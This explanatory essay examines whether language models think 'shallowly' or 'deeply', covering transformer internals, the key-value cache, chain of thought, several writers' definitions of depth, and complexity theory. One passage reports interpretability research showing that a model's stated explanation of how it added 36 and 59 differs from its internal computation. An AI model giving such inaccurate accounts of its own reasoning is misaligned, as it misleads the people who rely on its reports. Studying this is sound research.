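# Shallow and deep thinking as a description of how language models and people reason

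## How does a language model produce an answer?

Shallow thinking and deep thinking are labels from a debate over how language models compare with people. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. Many people who make the comparison hold that models think shallowly, by recalling and processing what they already have, while people can also think deeply and arrive at something new. The fullest statement of this view is a series of 2025 blog posts by the programmer Taylor G. Lunt. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt blamed the models' design, arguing that they have too few stages of processing in a row, are too wide, and lose their working memory after every word. One commenter doubted that "shallow" and "deep" were useful terms and preferred two narrower ones, knowledge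 integration (bringing what one learned in separate areas into one usable picture) and learning while problem solving (changing one's own representations or skills while working).

Lunt's diagnosis is partly right and partly wrong about how a language model works. Seeing which parts are right takes a little knowledge of what the model does between receiving a question and answering it.

### One short question, one new token

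*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary. It replaces each token with its vector and works only with numbers from then on. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, the transformer. Their network also added numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence, because nothing else in it recorded word order.

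The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For every position, the layer computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "is" with the keys at "Dallas", "capital" and so on, and the better a key matches, the more of that position's value moves to "is". Position *i* receives the sum of *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ over the positions *j* up to and including *i*. A function called softmax turns the match scores *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each key vector, into the shares *a*ᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to one. Later positions get a share of zero, so information only moves forward through the text.

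The second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. In the 2017 version, it expands the vector to four times as many numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and converts the result back to a vector of the original size.

Both parts add what they compute to a running vector at each position. An Anthropic paper from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes this vector as a memory that all the layers share. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, multiplying it once by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are converted to probabilities, and software either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. In this example, the result is "Austin". One run through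 the layers, ending in a new token, is called a forward pass. The software appends "Austin" to the text and starts another pass to get the next token, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

A model could answer the question in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the whole sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found activity in the middle of the stack that stood for Texas, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed the activity for "Dallas", the activity for "Texas" fell too, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced "Texas" with "California", it answered "Sacramento". So the model did use the intermediate step, within a single pass and without writing anything down, although it also used a memorised shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. The method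 studies a simplified stand-in for the model, and the researchers say it gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The California swap is better evidence because they made it in the real model.

### Layers and width

The number of layers sets how many stages a forward pass goes through in order. Width is how many values the network computes side by side at a stage. Lunt's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described in detail. It has 96 layers. The running vector at each position is 12,288 numbers long, and the feed-forward part stretches it to 49,152, which is the width that Lunt quoted. Lunt called this "an insanely wide, very shallow network" and concluded that the model cannot solve a problem that needs more than 96 steps per token. (What a fixed number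 of layers can and cannot compute is a question with some real theory behind it, and a later section takes it up.)

Brown and colleagues chose these proportions largely to spread the work evenly over their processors. Earlier research had suggested that, within a fairly broad range, the proportions do not strongly affect how accurately a model predicts text.

Layer counts have not risen since GPT-3, which had 96. Solar Open has 48 layers and a width of 4,096, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 61 layers and a width of 7,168 for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and 40 layers for the newer model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). All of these models are far more capable than GPT-3, so the improvement since 2020, at least in models whose designs are public, did not come from adding layers.

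### What stays between one token and the next

According to Lunt, a language model runs once to produce each token, and its intermediate states, or "working memory", are "completely wiped" before the next run. Lunt compared this to solving a hard problem while losing all memory of it every ten seconds, with time to write down one word before each loss.

The written text survives, as in Lunt's picture, but so do the keys and values that the model computed for each token. Because information only flows forward, the keys and values for "Dallas" stay the same however much text follows. The software stores them, for every layer and every token, in the key-value cache, and the model's attention reads from this cache when it works on a new token. The dimensions of GPT-3 imply about 2.4 million stored numbers per token (96 layers, with a key and a value of 12,288 numbers each). A chosen token carries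 very little information by comparison. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for one of their translation models, so each choice of token carries about 15 bits.

Several commenters put this to Lunt, who answered that the cache is only an optimisation, since the model could recompute everything in it from the text. That is true, but the image of the wiped memory is still wrong, because the new token gets access to the earlier results whether the software stores them or computes them again. Lunt then made a narrower point that holds up better, which is that the cache never includes the expanded vector inside each feed-forward part, 49,152 numbers long in GPT-3. Only the information that remains after that vector is reduced to 12,288 numbers reaches the cache. Radford Neal, one of the commenters, replied that the model can redo that work at a later position if necessary,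 and Lunt agreed that the complaint was about repeated computation, not lost information.

Each layer can also use only the output of the layers below it. For example, the vector that layer 40 produces for "Dallas" is available at later positions to layer 41 and the layers above it, but not to layer 40 or the layers below. A result computed near the top of the stack can therefore reach the lower layers only through the token that the model writes.

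The newest models keep a large but selective and somewhat lossy record of their earlier processing, so the commenter who objected to Lunt's terms overcorrected in writing that models "keep the entire earlier state around". Engineers compress the cache because a full one takes up a lot of expensive memory. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* merge the entries for groups of neighbouring tokens, and some of their layers then read only the merged entries that score as most relevant. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs just 890 bytes per token for its long-range cache, while GPT-3 would need nearly five million at two bytes per number. Its upper 20 layers also have no long-range record of their own. Outside a short window of recent tokens, they read entries derived from the output of the 20th layer, so anything the upper layers computed about a distant token is unavailable unless it made it into the text. The engineers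 still report that the model performs better overall than the previous one.

### Training and use

The multiplications above all use weights, which are numbers learned in training. In the first stage, the network predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, was trained on 300 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion. In later stages, DeepSeek's engineers trained copies of the model, each for a field such as mathematics or coding, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Finally, they trained a single model to imitate all of these specialists.

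After training, the weights normally stop changing, although some methods, covered in a later section, update them during use. A model that spends an hour on a problem ends with the same weights it started with, and any information it has gained while working is stored in the text and the cache.

A language model can still adapt, in a sense, to its prompt. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 often did much better at a task when the prompt included worked examples, typically 10 to 100 of them. They called this in-context learning. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% with several. Part of the gain came from the examples making clear that the answer should be exactly one word. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training, and people still disagree about this.

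### Chain of thought, reasoning models and agents

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and can read back as it continues. For the Dallas question, it might write that Dallas is in Texas before naming the capital. Each token it writes is fed back in at the first layer, so a result that took all the layers to compute can be the starting point for another pass through all of them.

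The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a dated bibliography on the essayist Gwern's website, includes posts from 2020 in which people on the forum 4chan got GPT-3 to work through arithmetic in the voice of a video game character. Researchers followed with "scratchpads" in 2021 and chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook that has been revised since, describes two forms of chain-of-thought prompting. One puts examples of worked reasoning into the prompt, and the other adds only the sentence "Let's think step by step".

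Lunt called chain of thought "a hack" that is better than nothing. One commenter replied by changing the thought experiment. In the new version, the person whose memory vanishes every ten seconds can think words straight into a text file that is always in view, and has had years of practice at living this way, as models get from training. The commenter granted that this person would still be worse off than the rest of us, but much better off than on the first day.

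A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a model adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But when the model is asked how it got the answer, its explanation is the standard school method of carrying the one. Written steps, or their absence, are therefore weak evidence about the steps inside the model.

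A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Edd Gent, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2025, described the usual method, in which developers have the model produce many chains of thought and reward those that lead to the best final answers. Kanishk Gandhi, a Stanford graduate student whom Gent interviewed, said that models trained this way had developed habits such as splitting a problem into simpler ones and backtracking to fix earlier mistakes. Lunt is right that a model cannot take back a token it has produced, but it can write that the last approach failed and try another, as reasoning models often do.

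Many of these models let the user choose how long they reason. DeepSeek's engineers report that the smaller V4 model performs comparably to the larger one on reasoning tasks when given a larger budget of thinking tokens. It still does worse on tests of knowledge, as one would expect if facts must already be in the weights while reasoning can use more passes.

An agent is a model inside a program that acts on what the model writes. If the model writes a request to search the web or run some code, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model's next pass continues from there. The model can also save notes to a file and reopen them after the original text has grown too long for it to take in at once. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can take in up to a million. Because agents read far more than they write, engineers built DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash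 to use about half as many weights per token when reading as when writing.

"What a language model can do" may therefore refer to a single forward pass, to thousands of passes joined by a chain of thought, or to an agent with tools and files. Lunt's argument from 96 layers is about a single forward pass, but most of the systems people use in late 2026 use a chain of thought or work as agents.

### Five things "deep" could mean

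There are at least five places in all this where a thinker, human or machine, could be called deep:

- Serial steps: how many operations the thinker can carry out one after another when each needs the result of the last.
- Lookahead: how many moves or actions into the future the thinker examines before choosing.
- Grasp of structure: how far the thinker works from the relations that decide the solution, whatever the problem's wording and appearance.
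- Learning during a problem: how far the thinker changes its own representations or skills in the course of working on the problem.
- New insight: whether the thinker arrives at an idea it did not have before, one that makes a hard problem easier.

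## What do people mean by shallow and deep thinking?

Lunt's posts are mainly about new insight, although Lunt's definition of deep thinking changed from one post to the next. Other people use "shallow" and "deep" to describe general problem-solving ability, knowledge of causes, the combining of several lines of reasoning, or simply longer computation. Two people who both call language models "shallow" can therefore mean quite different things.

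### Lunt's two definitions

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt wrote that deep thinking happens when "your unconscious mind makes new, useful connections". In Lunt's account, people cannot do it consciously, it feels like listening to a muse, and it produces clever jokes and brilliant ideas. Lunt also thought it happens more in therapy than in ordinary conversation, and took long pauses as a sign of it.

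Shallow thinking covers much more. It includes blurting out whatever comes to mind, but also slow, conscious work such as arithmetic, "however complex", and careful logical analysis. Lunt was responding to *AI 2027*, a forecast of superhuman AI that came with 193 pages of research. Lunt thought it less reasonable than the quick predictions that one of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, had made in 2021, and argued that those predictions came from deep, intuitive thinking. Lunt expected deep thinking to be "amazing or terrible" depending on how good a person's intuition for the subject is.

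*Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, Lunt's follow-up post, dropped the unconscious mind from the definition. It defined deep thinking as demanding thinking that generates new "critical insights", and shallow thinking as the use of insights one already has. A critical insight is a pattern or rule of thumb that makes a hard problem much easier. By Lunt's figures, chess has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games but only about 10⁴⁰ without obvious blunders, so a player who can recognise a blunder can ignore nearly all possible games. A beginner struggles to spot a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, while an intermediate player sees it immediately.

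Lunt's clearest example of deep thinking in this second sense is the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing millions of games against itself in three days, with no human strategies to copy. Lunt considered the finished program's play shallow because it only uses what the training found. He estimated that training took 10 to 100 billion times as much computation as playing a game. The first definition would cover this example only if a training algorithm had an unconscious mind.

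The definitions also differ on whether conscious work can be deep. Suppose a mathematician works through small cases on paper and eventually notices a pattern that solves the general problem. Under the first definition, the work on paper was shallow and only noticing the pattern could have been deep, while the second counts the whole laborious search as deep. The difference matters for language models because a written chain of thought looks a lot like the work on paper. Lunt accepted that a model could in theory teach itself chess this way, by writing out games and noting the lessons, but expected it to take an absurd amount of time and money.

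A third post, *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* (2025), combines the two definitions. Deep thinking takes a lot of computation, explores "vast idea spaces" and forms new connections, while shallow thinking is basically "memory + simple processing/arithmetic". The post also reports a board-game experiment. In Lunt's terms, finding a new way to judge the moves would be deep, but calculating several moves ahead is shallow, even though many people would call it depth in a chess player.

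### A joke, a long sum and a chess opening

Lunt argued that writing jokes takes deep thinking because nobody has found a step-by-step procedure for writing funny ones. A commenter objected that people come up with jokes too quickly for much repeated thought. Lunt replied that stand-up comedians write for hours every day to produce about an hour of clever jokes a year. He said a quick joke in conversation is usually not very clever, or is lucky, or comes from someone who has memorised a lot of "joke formats", and even then it is "not fully shallow".

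That reply fits the second definition better than the first. If filling in a known format is mostly shallow, the deep part must be inventing the format. Under the first definition, a good joke that pops into a funny person's head should be a perfect case of deep thinking, since it is new and the person did not work it out consciously.

A long arithmetic problem is shallow on the first definition because a person solves it consciously, one step after another. It is also shallow on the second, because the number of steps stays manageable as the numbers get longer, an idea Lunt borrowed from computational complexity theory. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 small multiplications and then a lot of adding, which is exhausting but requires no new ideas from someone who knows the method.

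A new idea can make some sums easier, though. According to a well-known story, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss had to add the numbers from 1 to 100 at school, saw that they form 50 pairs that each make 101, and wrote down 5,050. This looks like an insight in Lunt's sense, even though a patient child could have solved the problem without it. Gauss's strategy counts as deep under Lunt's second definition, because Lunt described deep thinking as "a class of strategies" and not a class of problems.

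Lunt also gave a test for whether a problem requires deep thinking. It does unless the problem is computationally simple, the thinker has memorised the solution, or the thinker has already learned from similar problems the insights that make it manageable. The answer therefore depends on what the thinker already knows.

Chess openings show how awkward this is in practice. Reciting a memorised opening is shallow on either definition. The Berlin Defence was well over a century old when it appeared against Garry Kasparov in the 2000 world championship, although Lunt says nobody used it before then. The match showed how well it held up against the best player in the world, and in Lunt's telling everyone used it afterwards. Somebody had to think hard to discover its strength, but later players could simply learn the result. The record of a game therefore can't show whether a player found the moves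 through deep thinking or remembered them.

Lunt accepted that to know whether a language model thought deeply, one has to inspect its workings, which is very hard, or know in advance what it had learned, which is also hard. This makes it difficult to refute the claim that models cannot think deeply. Whenever a model solves a hard problem, a sceptic can suppose that it picked up the key idea from somewhere. Lunt's example was a similar problem that someone solved 20 years ago on the Turkish internet. The same suspicion applies to people, who get most of their ideas from other people.

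Lunt's solution was to generate new games at random, with enough structure for a player to learn something but no useful resemblance to chess, Go or one another, so that a player could not rely on remembered strategies. Lunt thought a language model would so obviously fail that there was "no point running the experiment", but then tried a smaller version with hand-designed games.

### Lunt's claim about models and people

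Lunt concluded that all the recent gains in AI had come from better shallow thinking. The second post made the slightly weaker claim that models had made "very little progress on deep thinking". Lunt did not think rising test scores contradicted this. Problems in the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, have to be solvable by at least some of those students in a few hours. Lunt argued that a model that has seen millions of broadly similar problems can solve them with recall and routine processing. Lunt therefore expected language models to plateau.

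The claim is less dismissive of models than it sounds, because Lunt has a low opinion of most human thinking too. Lunt called this the "glorified autocomplete" view of language models, and added that 90% of human cognition is also glorified autocomplete and that "you can get pretty far" with it. But according to Lunt, it does not lead to clever jokes, good business ideas or scientific breakthroughs.

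Nobody measured the 90%. Lunt said, "I can't prove anything. I'm just guessing," and based the guess on using models for real programming work. Lunt compared this intuition to that of a mechanic who can tell what is wrong with an engine from the noise. Such judgements can be good. But Lunt was judging the models of 2025, and a model can fail a programming task for many reasons besides an inability to form new insights, such as not having information about the rest of the program.

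### A general algorithm under the habits

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, divides the mind differently in a comment on johnswentworth's 2023 post *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*. Ruthenis describes human minds as many heuristics (rules of thumb) "of variable levels of shallowness", as in language models, plus "a deeper general-intelligence algorithm". In this account, most people rely on the heuristics most of the time and use the general algorithm comparatively rarely, and some never apply it to their relationships, their politics or even their own field of work.

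Ruthenis and Lunt agree that much human thinking is the kind that models do, but they disagree about which human thinking is deep. Ruthenis associated deep thinking with slow, mindful thought and the heuristics with autopilot. Lunt's first definition puts deep thinking in the unconscious and counts all deliberate thought as shallow. A person working carefully through a logical argument is thinking deeply according to Ruthenis but shallowly under Lunt's first definition.

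Ruthenis had already set out the view at length in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay from earlier in 2023. It describes general intelligence as, among other things, a "heuristics generator" that can quickly work out good guidelines for acting in a new environment, without much trial and error. On this account, language models have only a huge stock of ready-made modules with blanks to fill in. Ruthenis gave the example of telling a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asking for 3 + vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that string used as a variable. It has learned something from the prompt, but only by putting a new name and value into a slot that training had prepared. Ruthenis thought that models do everything this way, at higher and higher levels of abstraction, and that only training can create new modules.

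A generator of heuristics sounds a lot like Lunt's second definition, since both involve coming up with new rules of thumb. But the generator is supposed to be quick, while Lunt's deep thinking is slow, takes a lot of effort, and finds its insights "essentially at random". Ruthenis also held that a system either has general intelligence or does not, with nothing in between. Lunt argued only that shallow and deep thinking differ in practice, and did not know whether they differ fundamentally.

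They also disagree about evidence. Ruthenis did not think testing a model on a new game would prove much, since the model might succeed by blending strategies from games it already knows. Inventing a new field of science on the fly would be proof, but Ruthenis expected that only a strongly superintelligent AI could do that, and by then the test would be useless.

One commenter on the essay doubted that there is any such threshold. People once thought that logic, planning, strategic games and art each required a core of generality, but engineers found ways to break each one down. The commenter added that any threshold may be so low that simple neural networks crossed it decades ago. Ruthenis answered that if true generality did not exist, we should see animals succeeding in ways no human could understand, yet people always seem able to work out what an octopus is doing and why. This is some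 evidence that human thinking is very general, but not much evidence that the generality comes from a single algorithm or that language models lack it.

### Deep knowledge

In the same discussion, johnswentworth said that the median machine-learning researcher lacks "deep models", meaning mental models of how things work. Suppose a training run is going badly. One researcher thinks the process is stuck in a poor solution, which leaves little to try except a different starting point. Another thinks it is moving slowly along the bottom of a long, narrow valley, which predicts the results of several different measurements. If the measurements don't match, the second researcher has to rethink several other beliefs too. The second mental model has more connected parts, and johnswentworth stressed that this is separate from whether it is true.

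The researcher Thomas Kwa replied that well over 5% of the papers at a recent conference seemed to have deep models behind them. Kwa suspected that many researchers have such models but reasonably trust experiments more than the models. Sometimes the method with the weaker justification works better. johnswentworth suggested that 10 to 20% of researchers have deep models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, has called some knowledge "deep" in a related sense since a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He considers reasoning surface-level when it extends a pattern past a change in its causes. For example, he accepted extending Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, from 2008 to 2015. Extending it past the arrival of superintelligent AI would be surface-level reasoning, because the law depends partly on how fast human engineers think. On this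 view, whether knowledge is deep enough depends on which changes in conditions it needs to cover.

Deep knowledge in this sense is more useful for ruling things out than for making precise predictions. Someone who understands thermodynamics can reject a design for a perpetual-motion machine without studying the details. Hanson and others have pointed out that it is hard to check a person's claim to have such knowledge about something like future AI, because there is little data and the knowledge yields few predictions.

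In Lunt's second sense, rejecting the perpetual-motion machine is shallow thinking because it only applies somebody else's insight, whereas discovering thermodynamics took deep thinking. Unlike Yudkowsky, who uses "deep" to describe what a person knows, Lunt uses it to describe how anyone came to know it.

Yudkowsky has also used "deep patterns" to mean patterns in the thinking that an artificial general intelligence would do. This sense seems closer to Ruthenis's general algorithm than to a piece of human knowledge. The contrast with current models came up in a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, when Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, referred to GPT-3's "shallow pattern-memorisation" abilities and asked whether they favoured a rival's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky granted that they were some evidence for a view close to the rival's.

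Teachers and psychologists also talk about deep understanding. For the psychologist Daniel Willingham, it means knowing the facts and also "how they fit together", which is close to what Lunt's critic called knowledge integration. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, disagreed with Willingham in *Education for the 21st Century*. He struggled to think of definitions of "deep" and "shallow" that would not make Willingham's statement circular. This is a fair worry about most uses of these words. Lunt's second definition answers it fairly well, because one can at least estimate how much searching an insight saves, as with the 10¹²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ games of chess.

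### "Shallow" in research on AI

AI researchers were arguing about shallowness long before language models. Expert systems were programs that imitated a specialist's judgement, often with hand-written if-then rules. *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems* (Karp and Wilkins, 1989) describes how people often dismissed the first generation of these systems because shallow methods supposedly had fatal flaws. Among other things, critics thought such systems would be unable to handle novel cases or degrade gracefully. People make much the same complaint about language models today.

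*Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) gives "shallow" a narrower, testable meaning. In this sense, a shallow reasoner can follow one chain of facts but has trouble combining the results of several. One set of puzzles in the paper is about regions in space. Exactly one of eight relations holds between any two regions, for example that they are apart, touch or partly overlap. If region A touches B from outside and B partly overlaps C, five of the eight relations between A and C remain possible. A chain of such facts usually leaves several candidates, so the solver has to follow several chains from the first region to the last and keep only the relation that all of them allow.

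The prompt included the table of rules for combining relations, so the models did not need to know it. On chains of nine steps, o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, was right 90% of the time with one chain, 48% with two and 30% with three. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each figure comes from only 50 puzzles, but the drop is much too large to be noise. Models without reasoning training did little better than chance on all but the simplest puzzles. They improved a lot after training on tens of thousands of examples, partly by learning the shortcut that if all but one of the links in a chain are between identical regions, the remaining link gives the answer.

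These puzzles require only shallow thinking by Lunt's test, because a known procedure solves them in a manageable number of steps, as Khalid and colleagues point out. So o3-mini struggled with the kind of thinking that Lunt says models have become good at. The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, since o3-mini was the strongest reasoning model tested.

### "Deep" as a product name

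Companies use the word more loosely. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about new AI models, quoted Google's announcement that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 10 of 12 problems in a September 2025 programming contest, within the five hours given to human contestants. OpenAI sells Deep Research, which the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists as an agent that reasons over large amounts of online information. In a guide that Willison also quoted, Anthropic recommends including the word "think" in a request to its coding tool, Claude Code, to trigger an "extended thinking mode".

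"Deep" in these names roughly means that the system uses more computation or reads more before it answers a question. The extra computation may well produce better answers, but it could consist entirely of what Lunt calls shallow thinking. Lunt would probably put the programming contest in the same category as the Mathematical Olympiad.

| Speaker | What depth is | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
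| Lunt, first post | New connections made by the unconscious mind | A clever joke or idea that came from no known format or procedure |
| Lunt, second post | Costly thinking that yields a new insight | Success on a hard problem by a thinker who did not already have the key insights |
| Ruthenis | A general algorithm that creates new heuristics | Inventing a new field of science |
| johnswentworth | A mental model with many connected parts | One surprise leads the person to revise many other expectations |
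| Yudkowsky, on knowledge | Understanding the causes behind a pattern | Conclusions that still hold when circumstances change |
| Khalid and colleagues | Combining several chains of reasoning | Accuracy that holds up as the number of chains grows |
| AI companies | More computation or reading per question | Longer reasoning or more sources consulted |

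## Is deep thinking a harder kind of computation?

One commenter told Lunt that people had been announcing the limits of language models for seven years, had been wrong each time, and would need a different kind of objection. Lunt replied that the distinction between deep and shallow thinking is "real and fundamental", because deep thinking is "non-polynomial in its time complexity". This goes further than the post, which left that question open. "Non-polynomial" has an exact meaning, so the claim is easier to test than claims about muses and insights.

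### Polynomial time, exponential time and P versus NP

Time complexity describes how the number of steps a method takes grows as the problem gets bigger. The size of the problem, *n*, might be the number of digits to multiply or the number of cities on a route. A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². It takes exponential time if adding one to *n* multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ. At *n* = 10, *n*² is 100 steps and 2ⁿ is 1,024, but at *n* = 100 they are 10,000 and roughly 10³⁰.

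P is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. Finding the solution to a Sudoku can be painstaking, for example, but checking a completed grid takes seconds (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, 2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the larger example of someone at Facebook trying to find 300 users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them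 would give a fast method for all.

Nobody has proved whether P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Lunt's assumption that P does not equal NP is safe. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that it is true at 96%. Fortnow also believes that P does not equal NP, but does not expect to live to see a proof.

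Lunt also treats every non-polynomial problem as exponential, and admits in a footnote that this is a simplification. Some running times fall between polynomial and exponential. A method that takes 2 to the power √*n* steps is non-polynomial, yet at *n* = 1,000 it needs only about three billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. A method that takes 2 to the power *n* steps would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. The distinction matters more than it did when Lunt wrote, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that one of the standard hard problems needs fully exponential time. The refutation briefly made Aaronson slightly less confident that P and NP differ.

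### Creative leaps

Lunt's reason for putting deep thinking outside P comes from Aaronson's 2006 post *Reasons to believe*, which gave ten arguments that P does not equal NP. The ninth was that if they were equal, there would be "no special value in 'creative leaps'". Anyone who could follow a proof would be Gauss, anyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart, and anyone who could recognise a good investment strategy would be Warren Buffett. Lunt called this "basically the distinction" between shallow and deep thinking, and reasoned that since we plainly don't live in that world, curing cancer, writing bestsellers and drafting good laws must not be polynomial problems.

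A reader asked Aaronson at the time whether finding groups of mutual friends is really as rich as creativity in general. Aaronson answered that it is as rich as any creativity whose results a computer can check quickly, such as proving theorems and finding compact theories that explain a set of observations. He conceded that Mozart was "a tougher sell" than Gauss or Buffett. Most of Lunt's examples are also hard to check quickly. No program can quickly confirm that a joke is clever or that a law will work well, and confirming that a drug cures cancer takes years of trials.

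A problem can also be solvable in polynomial time even if people find the method hard to invent. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 takes polynomial time with or without Gauss's trick. A more serious example is the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The best guaranteed method already took only slightly more than linear time, meaning that the number of steps was almost proportional to the size of the network. Finding a linear-time method was a major open problem for decades, until three researchers published a solution in November 2026, with the main ideas coming from an AI model. The solution took insight by any ordinary standard, even though the problem was already known to be solvable in polynomial time.

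Lunt could reasonably answer that the hard problem was finding the algorithm, not the tree, but that changes the subject from how fast a method runs to how hard it was to discover.

### Ten moves ahead

An insight can greatly shrink an exponential search, as chess shows. In *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, Lunt estimates that a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking three moves ahead (a move, a reply and another move) means considering 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 lines of play. If experience has taught the player to recognise that only three moves are worth considering at each turn, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lines to consider.

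| Moves ahead | Lines with 35 moves per position | Lines with 3 moves per position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42,875 | 27 |
| 10 | about 2.8 quadrillion | 59,049 |
| 20 | about 7.6 × 10³⁰ | about 3.5 billion |

The full search ten moves deep would take 87 million years at one line per second, and the reduced one about 16 hours. The player will sometimes miss a brilliant move that looks like a blunder, but will still play far better than someone who tries to consider everything.

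This supports Lunt's account of why insights are valuable but undermines the claim about time complexity. Experience has reduced the multiplier from 35 to 3, but the right-hand column still grows exponentially, because the number of lines triples with every extra move. Lunt counts looking ahead with a borrowed rule of thumb as shallow thinking, but it is still an exponential search, feasible only because ten is a small number.

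### What a complexity class leaves out

Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a family of problems grows with the problem size, *n*. "Curing cancer" is a single problem, so it has no *n*. If there is a drug that works, a program that prints its formula would run in a fraction of a second, and the difficulty is finding that program. Chess on an ordinary board has a fixed size too. Computer scientists have proved that chess takes exponential time if the board can be arbitrarily large and games can go on indefinitely, but that result doesn't establish how much computation the 8 × 8 game needs. The term "polynomial" can also mislead. If the group of friends always has exactly 300 members, trying every group takes polynomial time, but with an exponent of 300. Lunt acknowledges "a bit of an abuse of terminology" here.

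If P does not equal NP, then no method is fast on every instance of the hard problems in NP, though many instances may still be easy. Fortnow points out in a post on Computational Complexity that programs and neural networks could still work fine on the problems people care about. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, gives several reasons why this happens. Real problems often have symmetries or other structure that makes them easier. People often need only a better solution than their competitors', and they drop a train of thought when they sense that it would lead to a hopeless search.

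The same limit applies to brains. In the first post, Lunt suggests that the unconscious mind explores many paths "in some kind of parallel way", but parallel search helps very little when the number of paths grows exponentially. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Even on the very generous assumption that each one could examine a separate line of play, the brain could look only about seven moves further ahead than a single neuron in the same time. Lunt also observes that humanity spreads its searches over many minds, but eight billion people searching in parallel would look only six to seven moves further ahead than one person.

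If deep thinking requires exhaustively searching an exponential space, people can't do it either. If it only requires good rules of thumb for avoiding most of the search, nothing in complexity theory prevents a language model from finding them. Aaronson calls it a "forehead-bangingly common" mistake to think that P ≠ NP would stop computers from replacing mathematicians. In Aaronson's view, machines that overtake us would still lack a general-purpose method for mathematical discovery, as we do today.

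Mathematicians manage partly by choosing questions that they have some hope of answering. Fermat's Last Theorem looked like an isolated puzzle until the 1980s, when mathematicians connected it to the theory of elliptic curves, and Andrew Wiles proved it a decade later. Aaronson thinks that hard problems are very often solved this way, by linking them to a large body of connected knowledge. Lunt thinks instead that "each deep problem is its own exponential space", that progress on one does not necessarily help with another, and that a researcher must explore at random whatever existing insights can't rule out. The history of mathematics fits Aaronson's view better, and so does a recent result on colouring the plane. Gasarch (2026) explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that OpenAI's model found a new approach to this problem after searching had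 reached its limits.

### Can anyone check a deep solution?

Lunt's claims about checking solutions are also in tension. The argument from creative leaps assumes that solutions are hard to find but easy to recognise. But an appendix to *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* says that nobody can verify the solution to an arbitrary exponential problem in polynomial time, and concludes that testing for deep thinking will itself take deep thinking.

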